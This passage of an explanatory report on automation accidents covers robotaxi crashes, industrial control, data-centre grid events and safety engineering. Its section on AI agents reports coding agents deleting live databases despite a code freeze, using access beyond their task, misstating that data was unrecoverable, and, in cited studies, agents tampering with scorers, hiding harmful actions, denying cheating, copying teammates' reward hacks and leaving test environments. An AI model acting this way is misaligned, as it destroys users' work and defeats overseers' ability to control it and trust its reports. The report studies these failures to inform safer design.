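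The software located the impact from the object's last tracked position. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject that position, and the car drove on. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them.

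Cruise had avoided one of Uber's mistakes. After a collision, its software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person, so uncertainty about what the object was did no harm in this accident. But the software made no similarly cautious assumption about where the object was.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made one rear wheel turn by a different amount from the others. The software detected the mismatch and stopped the car. This check had nothing to do with recognising people, but without it the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

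Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) objects to the name because the risk may not be minimal. Pulling over is sensible when a sensor fails and the main danger is traffic from behind, but it is the wrong response when somebody is under the car. The protection system at Moerdijk had a similar flaw, because it trapped gas by closing an outlet.

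In August 2023, a long line of Cruise cars had blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and Koopman suspects that criticism of such incidents influenced Cruise's decision to have its cars move out of the way. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. Staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so the wait could have been short, and blocking a lane for that time seems a minor problem by comparison. A rule that cars must wait would need exceptions for places such as railway crossings, where staying put could be worse.

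It is less clear whether the robotaxi should have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. (By that measure, Uber's one-second delay was far too short for a driver to react unless they had already seen the danger.) But Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

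Koopman criticises Exponent for switching between human and robotic standards. If the car's makers advertise superhuman reactions, they cannot reasonably excuse it for being no faster than a person. The car had also had 2.9 seconds since the Nissan struck the pedestrian, and someone being hit a few feet away is reason enough to slow down. There is no dispute about what happened after the impact, as Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have checked before driving on.

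### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day the company met state and federal officials and tried to show them a full video, which it expected to "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably spoiled three of the showings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in those meetings. San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials did get a full explanation. Journalists saw only a clip that left out the dragging, and two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, also omitted it. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan.

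Quinn Emanuel found bad judgement and poor leadership but no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that it did not interview the regulators and that its clients were Cruise and GM. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission was part of a deal that deferred prosecution, but it is still stronger evidence than an inquiry that Cruise itself commissioned.

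California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine on top of the $1.5 million it already owed NHTSA for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*). Cruise has since closed.

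### Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google, whose cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's comparison with people driving in the same areas over the same period. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, using fewer miles:

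| Who did the study | Driverless miles | Crashes counted | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220 million | Serious or fatal injury | 94% fewer |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 220 million | Airbag deployed | 82% fewer |
| IIHS | 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |

Waymo says the first figure amounts to 47 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, chance could easily have made the number higher, but even nine would have been 82 per cent below the human figure. An earlier Waymo analysis, with data to December 2025, also found 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, the kind of harm that Uber and Cruise caused.

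Waymo chose the method for its own study, and some safety advocates consider its data incomplete, as Hawkins (2026) reports. The IIHS study is a useful check because its researchers had no stake in the company. They excluded minor bumps, which driverless companies must report but human drivers often don't, and found that only 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes were likely to have met the police standard. The smaller reduction they found may partly reflect the kind of crash they counted, since a careful car can still be hit from behind, as Uber's test cars were in 25 of their 37 earlier incidents.

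Together the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. They do not establish this for other companies. IIHS had mileage figures only for Waymo, so it could not calculate a rate for the others. Deaths are too rare for 220 million miles of driving to give a precise comparison of death rates.

A low average accident rate does not rule out a dangerous flaw in an unusual situation. Cruise said that the San Francisco accident was its first involving a pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. Its chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and kept the other cars on the road.

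### One flaw in every car

All of Cruise's driverless cars could have made the same mistake. The company's recall in November 2023 covered 950 of them. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) quotes Cruise as saying that, with one software update, the car "would have remained stationary" in the October accident. An update can correct a whole fleet faster than 950 human drivers could learn from one driver's mistake. But Cruise kept running driverless cars in California for three weeks after the accident, until the state intervened. It could have kept them parked, or at least programmed them to stay still after any collision, while engineers worked out what had gone wrong.

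The argument from rarity gets weaker as a fleet grows. Waymo's cars were driving over four million miles a week by the time of its 170-million-mile analysis. At that rate, a situation that comes up once in five million miles occurs about every nine days. The company therefore discovers rare flaws sooner but has less time to repair them before they cause another accident.

An update can also introduce a new flaw across the whole fleet, so past crash rates only partly predict the next version's. A company can limit the damage by testing the update on a few cars first. It must then make sure the rest receive it, since Knight Capital's losses began with one server that had not received an update.

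Driverless cars can also overwhelm the remote staff who support them if too many need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said the cars had sent requests to remote staff for confirmation before proceeding, and that a sudden rise in these requests had caused delays. Koopman's remedy for the Cruise accident would work well for one car after a collision, but a company that relies on remote confirmation also needs enough staff to handle requests from hundreds of cars at once.

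### Which lessons apply to weapons

Uber's mistake with changing labels is relevant to any weapon that recognises its own targets. If a drone's software labels an object a military truck, then a bus, then a truck again, the changes are a reason not to attack. Designers can require a label to stay the same for several seconds before the weapon can attack, and can make the software keep its record of the object's movements when the label changes. A military that connects a new targeting system to an old weapon may also be tempted to switch off a safeguard that interferes with it, as Uber did with the Volvo's automatic braking.

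A safe default is harder to choose for a weapon than for a car. A car can nearly always stop, and stopping is usually safe, though pulling over may not be. A drone that breaks off its attack still carries a live explosive, and an air defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile through.

Militaries would find it even harder to obtain the kind of evidence Waymo has. Waymo's cars drive on much the same streets and encounter much the same behavior month after month, and pedestrians do not study the software to defeat it. An enemy who learned that the software erased an object's track when it changed the object's label could cover or uncover a vehicle to trigger the change. A system's good record in last year's fighting might therefore not predict how well it performs this year. Software fixes would also take longer to reach weapons. A robotaxi company can update cars that are always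 connected, but an army's weapons may be in storage or at the front. The corrected Patriot software, for example, reached Dhahran a day too late.

Road accidents are also much easier to learn from. The NTSB published Uber's data almost second by second, so other developers could check their own software for the same fault. Cruise gave an incomplete account of its accident, but this soon came out because police, firefighters and several regulators had their own information. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that robotaxi companies should share the lessons of their accidents as airlines do. Militaries can share such lessons with allies, but publishing a weapon's recognition errors would also show an enemy how to exploit them.

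## AI agents and automated control in industry

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that receives a goal in ordinary words, chooses a step, carries it out on a computer, reads the result and chooses the next step. It has many more options than a driverless car's software, whose engineers know in advance that it can do little besides steer, accelerate and brake. A fixed controller, such as a thermostat or MCAS on the 737 MAX, follows the same rules every time, so an engineer can list every command it could send, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that can run any command on a server.

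The damage an agent can do depends mainly on its permissions. To change a database, a program usually presents a token, a long password that determines what its holder can do. If a company gives an agent a token that allows deletion, the agent can delete data during any task, even one that only requires reading the data.

### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit is a service where users describe the software they want and an agent writes and runs it. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out in July 2025. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) adds that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent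 any change to the live system. The agent ran commands on the live database anyway and deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The freeze was evidently only an instruction. If anyone had withdrawn the agent's permission to change the database, its commands would have failed.

When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and panicked, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model produces an explanation when asked, and that explanation may not match what led to the commands. The record of the commands is much better evidence.

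The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, which could have made the loss permanent. He tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin had at first believed the agent, an understandable case of automation bias, since it had just been working on the database and he had not read the manual.

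Replit's chief executive apologised. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts. Whatever the details, an agent that worked on a copy of the database, with no token for the live one, could have made the same mistake without harming anybody's records.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, its founder, Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers cannot operate their businesses without the software.

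An AI coding agent was working in staging, a test copy of a startup's system, when it tried to solve a problem by deleting data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the access tokens for Railway, which hosted the data, had such broad permissions that the agent could reach the live system from staging. Railway's API allowed a single command to erase a whole storage volume without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, so they were lost too.

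Keeping the backups there exposed both copies to a common-cause failure, like *Challenger*'s main and spare seals. A failed disk could have destroyed both copies without any AI involved. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model's decision. He had a reason to blame his supplier, but he was probably right, because an employee with the same token could have done the same damage by mistyping a command.

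PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but recovered it a few days later. It then extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to commands from programs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The delay is a good example of loosening a tightly coupled system. Nobody could have intervened in the nine seconds the deletion took, but a company has a fair chance of noticing a missing database within two days.

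Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, destroying months of work.

These cases became news because they were dramatic. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathered 3,607 complaints about agents from programmers' forums and similar sites and used a language model to classify them. The model labelled 622 as destructive actions and 237 as unauthorised access. About 79 per cent of all the complaints described negligible or minor harm, while 121 described severe harm, meaning critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, so they cannot show how often agents cause accidents.

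### How often agents break the rules of a task

Controlled tests can measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes such a test, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

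| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The exact order near the top is uncertain, because the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. A developer's name is a poor guide to a model's rank, since Google's models appear both near the top and in last place. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the public ones.

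A company that uses agents all day could see some cheating even from the agent with the best score. If an agent had a 0.8 per cent chance of cheating on each task, independent of the others, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 tasks would be 55 per cent. At 4.1 per cent, it would be over 98 per cent. Real tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and most cheats would do little harm. But a company that runs thousands of tasks should plan for some cheating.

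Telling AI agents not to cheat usually reduces cheating but does not reliably prevent it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 runs checked. Without a warning, the agents cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs. With the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a warning increased the cheating. Cybersecurity tasks may invite more cheating than office work, so the rates may not apply there. The result is consistent with the Replit accident, where the instruction to change nothing was the only barrier.

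Asking an AI agent afterwards whether it cheated is not a dependable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated and that most did not admit it when asked.

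Agents that work in teams can also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

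These experiments matter for any company that plans to have one agent check another's work. Two agents that share a record are not independent, even if they run on different models, because the second can copy a shortcut it sees the first one take. Removing a cheat from the shared record before other agents see it may prevent copying better than labelling it as rejected.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed that agents left test environments and reached other systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents built on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

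### Learned models in physical plants

Failures in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, can cause damage that a company cannot undo by restoring a backup, such as a burst reactor. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint advice on using AI in these systems. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), describes where plants use AI and where they might use it. Some modern controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect faults, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. In control rooms, models look for early signs of trouble and alert the operators. Other models predict when a machine will need maintenance. Companies mostly use large language models in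 their business offices, sometimes with data exported from the plant.

In a few places, machine-learning software operates equipment directly. Google said in 2018 that software from its sister company DeepMind was controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. The software calculated new settings every five minutes, a local control system checked that they were within safe limits, and the operators could take over at any time. In Japan, the chemical company ENEOS Materials adopted a machine-learning controller from the equipment maker Yokogawa in 2023, after a 35-day trial in 2022. The controller sets the valves of a distillation column, a small part of the plant.

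Both arrangements are close to what CISA and its partners later recommended. They advise companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Wherever possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the plant's network. Companies should first test a model away from the live plant, then set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to a person. They should also log the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an employee's actions.

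The agencies, whose advice is all voluntary, also ask companies to consider whether they need AI at all, since a simpler, established method may do the job. In line with Perrow's argument, they warn that AI can couple a plant's actions more tightly and so make cascading failures more likely.

The document lists many risks but gives no example of an accident that a learned model caused in a plant, whereas specific accidents with coding agents are on record. The lack of examples may mean that the limits work, that few plants have given AI much control, or that companies do not publish their failures. The hazards below are therefore only plausible, although older automation has caused similar accidents.

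Conditions can drift away from the data a model was trained on. Raw materials change, pipes clog and sensors age. A model trained before the catalyst changed at Moerdijk would not have reflected the effects of that change, which the staff did not know about either. CISA advises operators to watch for such drift and to check a model's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature and vibration sensors or their own senses.

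Sensor drift is more dangerous when an optimiser runs a plant close to a safety limit. Suppose a reactor becomes unsafe at 200 degrees, and operators have always kept it at 190. A learned optimiser holds it at 198 because it makes more product at that temperature. The thermometer then ages until it reads three degrees too low. The true temperature would have been a harmless 193 under the old practice, but with the optimiser it is 201. The optimiser is working correctly according to its measurements, but it has used up the margin that protected the plant against errors nobody knew about. A separate thermometer connected to an automatic shutdown would catch the problem, provided it did not age in the same way.

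Operators can also lose the skill to take over. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may forget how to run equipment manually and miss dangers that the AI misses. Hawley saw something similar in Patriot crews. The problem could be worse in a plant in one respect, because an operator there may go years without needing to take over.

The agencies' main safeguard is a person who can correct the AI, but they also expect AI to make that person less capable. They recommend training and written procedures, and argue that involving operators in decisions keeps them in practice. That last claim seems right if the operators actually make decisions, but approving a long series of correct recommendations is much closer to watching than to operating. A plant could instead schedule regular shifts without the AI, which would reduce efficiency somewhat but show whether the crew can still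 run it unaided.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

There have already been several near misses involving the electricity supply of the data centres behind AI. They occurred because so much conventional protective equipment reacted at the same moment.

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line, then tried to reconnect it, because many faults disappear by themselves. This fault persisted, and the equipment tried three times from each end, causing six voltage dips in the surrounding area in 82 seconds. During each dip, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds.

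About 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres, then dropped off the grid. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, found that the data centres' own protection systems had switched them to backup power. The utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the demand.

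Most of the data centres that disconnected did so on the third voltage dip, which alone removed about 1,260 megawatts of load. Many data centres count voltage dips, and if there are three within a minute, they typically switch to backup power and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the utility's repeated attempts to reconnect the line and the data centres' counting.

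Because supply now exceeded demand, the grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. Neither change was dangerous this time, but planners had prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station and had not expected so many customers to disconnect at once.

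Every device did what its owner had set it to do, as at Moerdijk. Small changes to either side's settings would have prevented most of the loss. NERC's timings show that no more than four of the six dips fell within any one minute, so data centres set to disconnect only after a fifth dip in a minute would have stayed connected. Their batteries could have covered each dip, which lasted only a fraction of a second. The utility could also have waited longer between attempts. Neither side had an obvious reason to change its settings, because neither was planning around the other's.

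Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon, explains in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* why the settings were so similar. Switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive, so cautious settings make sense for each building. As the industry grew, companies copied their designs from site to site, and the copies all reacted to the same dip. Savalia's criticism of the industry is more credible because his employer would have to pay for some of the remedies he recommends. The problem resembles the flaw shared by Cruise's fleet of cars, except that no single company can send an update to all the data centres.

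A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025. The largest loss came on 22 July 2026, when one line failed in Northern Virginia. PJM, which runs the grid there and in all or part of twelve other states, reported that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4 per cent. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance within its limits in nine minutes, and the grid suffered no serious harm.

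The second wave in 2026 is the most worrying detail because some data centres reacted to a disturbance that other data centres had caused. In 2024, they had reacted to dips from a faulty line. If a larger first wave produced a larger rise in voltage, more data centres could disconnect, and power stations might begin to disconnect as well.

People can do little once such a loss begins. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that the drops, and the large swings in demand that NERC has also observed, happen within seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses". Prevention therefore depends on settings that engineers choose beforehand. NERC first issued recommendations, then in May 2026 a more urgent alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert named seven "essential actions"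 for grid companies, such as studying how data centres behave during faults. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) says that the companies had to answer 33 questions about these actions by 3 August, but faced no penalty for failing to carry them out.

Wind and solar farms also used to disconnect during minor faults, and mandatory standards eventually replaced the voluntary guidelines for them. Data centres seem to be following the same path. Six days before the July 2026 event, federal regulators ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for them by the end of the year. PJM says these standards will not yet specify which voltage dips a data centre must withstand without disconnecting, but it expects such a requirement in 2027. Texas has its own rule, which took effect in August 2026.

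## Engineering methods for preventing accidents

When a system can fail within seconds, as the data centres' power supply did, engineers have to find the dangers and build in protections before it is switched on. Most of their methods for doing this are older than machine learning. Some work much less well on systems that use learned models, while others work almost as well as before.

### Hazard analysis

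Traditional hazard analysis examines what would happen if each part or step of a system failed. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, Naval Postgraduate School, 2021) applies this method to an air defence engagement, from detecting a target to checking whether it was destroyed. The hazards it covers include AI aids whose poor training data could lead to an attack on something that is not hostile, and crews who distrust an aid and fail to act on good advice, the opposite of automation bias. This method is less useful for accidents that happen even though every part works, as at Moerdijk.

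Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it. Suppose a company wants a learned model to run a chemical reactor that becomes unsafe at 200 degrees.

The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a toxic release, and then the hazards that could lead to them. They restate each hazard as a constraint. If the hazard is a reactor temperature above 200 degrees, the constraint is that the temperature must stay below 200.

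Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive. The model sets the feed, heating and cooling valves and receives readings from a thermometer and a pressure gauge. Operators watch a screen and can take over. Engineers retrain the model and receive monthly production figures. The diagram already shows a gap, because those figures don't include how often the reactor nearly overheated.

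In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the command to open the cooling valve:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The model does not give it | The temperature climbs while the valve stays shut |
| The model gives it in the wrong situation | The model cools a half-warm reactor during a restart, so unreacted feed builds up and later reacts all at once |
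| The timing is wrong | The valve opens when the reaction is already producing heat faster than the cooling can remove it |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The valve shuts because the thermometer at the wall shows a drop, while the middle is still hot |

Designers could easily miss the second case, because cooling a reactor sounds safe.

Finally, the analysts ask what could cause each unsafe action. The model might cool the reactor during a restart because its training data came only from normal operation, or because the thermometer reads too high. Its objective might penalise fast heating but not unreacted feed. A correct command can also fail because the valve sticks. Each cause leads to a requirement. For example, the company could keep the model switched off during restarts and fit a device that shuts the feed valve whenever the reactor is too cold.

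Several publications since 2025 have applied STPA to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a hazard could arise even if every AI in a system operates as trained, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software met its specification. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) examines the hazard of a model's capabilities outgrowing its safeguards. It derives the constraint that the system must detect such a mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they cover. In the reactor, an update that gave the model control of another valve would have to wait until the safety limits covered that valve too.

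Industrial designers have also adopted the method. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) recommends it for AI in safety-related systems because it covers the interactions between equipment, people and procedures. *E-LENS* (2025) extends the method to losses such as unfairness.

These publications identified hazards and requirements, but gave no evidence that anyone had fewer accidents afterwards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites the best figure for STPA's benefits, which comes from a Google pilot study of ordinary software services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That would be a good use of their time, although it is easier to see what an analysis would have prevented after the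 incidents have happened.

STPA also produces many documents. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to handle them. This could save time, but a model that overlooks a hazard may still produce a convincing table, so people would have to check for omissions as well as errors.

The last step is the hardest for learned models, because an analyst cannot tell from a model's parameters which inputs would make it cool the reactor at the wrong time. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to models trained by trial and error, searches for causes of dangerous commands by experiment and retrains the model to remove them. The experiments can find causes that no analyst would think of, but can also miss any that do not arise during the tests. The first three steps do not depend on reading the model, so an analyst can still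 work out which commands are dangerous and block them from outside the model.

### Independent safety limits

An interlock is a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds. For example, an interlock stops a microwave oven from heating while its door is open. The manufacturer of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, removed hardware interlocks that the previous model had and relied on software instead. A software fault that had been harmless in the older machine then caused the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Kroll and colleagues cite the case as an example of overconfidence in a design.

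An interlock blocks one action, but a vehicle or reactor may also need active control to return it to a safe state. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system while a monitor checks its state. If the system approaches a dangerous state, the monitor switches control to a much simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. The backup may run the system slowly or inefficiently, since it only has to keep it safe.

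The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain this with a car heading towards a wall. The car breaks no safety rule until it hits the wall, but it becomes unable to stop in time before then. Its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 400/16, or 25 metres, so a monitor must apply the brakes while the car is still at least 25 metres from the wall.

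The same reasoning applies to the reactor. Suppose its temperature can rise by 2 degrees a minute and keeps rising at that rate for three minutes after the emergency cooling starts. The cutoff then has to act by 194 degrees to keep the reactor below 200. If the thermometer can read three degrees too low, the cutoff has to act at a reading of 191. A company that wants to run the reactor at 198 degrees to make more product would first have to install faster cooling.

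This design suits learned models well because the proof of safety does not depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues note that verification gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. These researchers still advise having some confidence in the main controller. The proof assumes that the engineers' equations describe the real system, which may not be true if the system changes without anybody knowing, as the chemistry at Moerdijk did.

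Since 2014, the F-16 fighter has used an automatic backup for its human pilot, who may lose consciousness in a hard turn. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots can override it.

A student pilot lost consciousness while flying a jet over Arizona in May 2016. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor did not know at first whether the system or the student had saved the jet, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, but the cockpit recording showed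 that the system had engaged while the student was unconscious.

Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed helped develop the system and sells it, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a similar, older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In 2016, the air force expected the system to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s.

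The laboratory, which also helped develop Auto GCAS, says that 75 per cent of F-16 deaths occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The count of saves cannot confirm the 98 per cent figure, because it leaves out any equipped aircraft that crashed anyway. The record is still impressive, since an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground has little chance of recovering without the system.

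The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept pulling them out of normal manoeuvres. Uber faced the same problem with false alarms and chose to delay its car's braking. Auto GCAS can prevent collisions with little interference because it waits until almost the last moment to act. It can wait that long because the ground does not move and the recovery manoeuvre is predictable.

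The system worked by the early 1990s but took a long time to reach pilots, because the air force halted the programme over a study of crash data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had counted accidents without comparing them with hours flown. With flying hours included, most deaths in fighters turned out to come from pilots reacting too slowly or being incapacitated, rather than from combat or mechanical faults.

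Other forces are still waiting for the automatic ground collision avoidance system. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that Taiwan's military wrote to an American general asking for faster installation after a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is about to start fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

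A safety limit has to use a quantity that a simple device can measure, such as altitude, temperature, the share prices that trigger an exchange's circuit breaker, the number of MCAS commands or a drone's distance from a boundary. No instrument measures whether a building is a school. If the monitor needs a learned model to recognise what it is protecting, it will be subject to that model's errors.

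Existing limits also don't cover some dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that safety filters for driverless cars mainly check whether the car will hit something or leave the road. They do not check whether a command would later send the car into a restricted area or leave it unable to finish its journey.

Even when a danger can be measured, the switching rule can be hard to set. If the rule is too cautious, the backup takes over so often that the complex controller is of little use. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes the difficulty to working out which states the backup can still recover from. A short formula is enough for a car facing a wall, but a drone flying between buildings in gusty wind requires far more calculation, and engineers may have to accept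 a rough estimate with a wide safety margin.

### Redundancy

A second safeguard helps only if it works when the first one fails. Suppose a reactor has two automatic cutoffs, and each fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If they fail independently, both will fail once in every million times they are needed.

Suppose that 5 per cent of each cutoff's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a technician miscalibrating both thermometers. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Independent failures of both add about 0.9 in a million, for a total of about 51 in a million, roughly 50 times the first estimate.

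A third cutoff barely helps if the shared cause defeats it as well:

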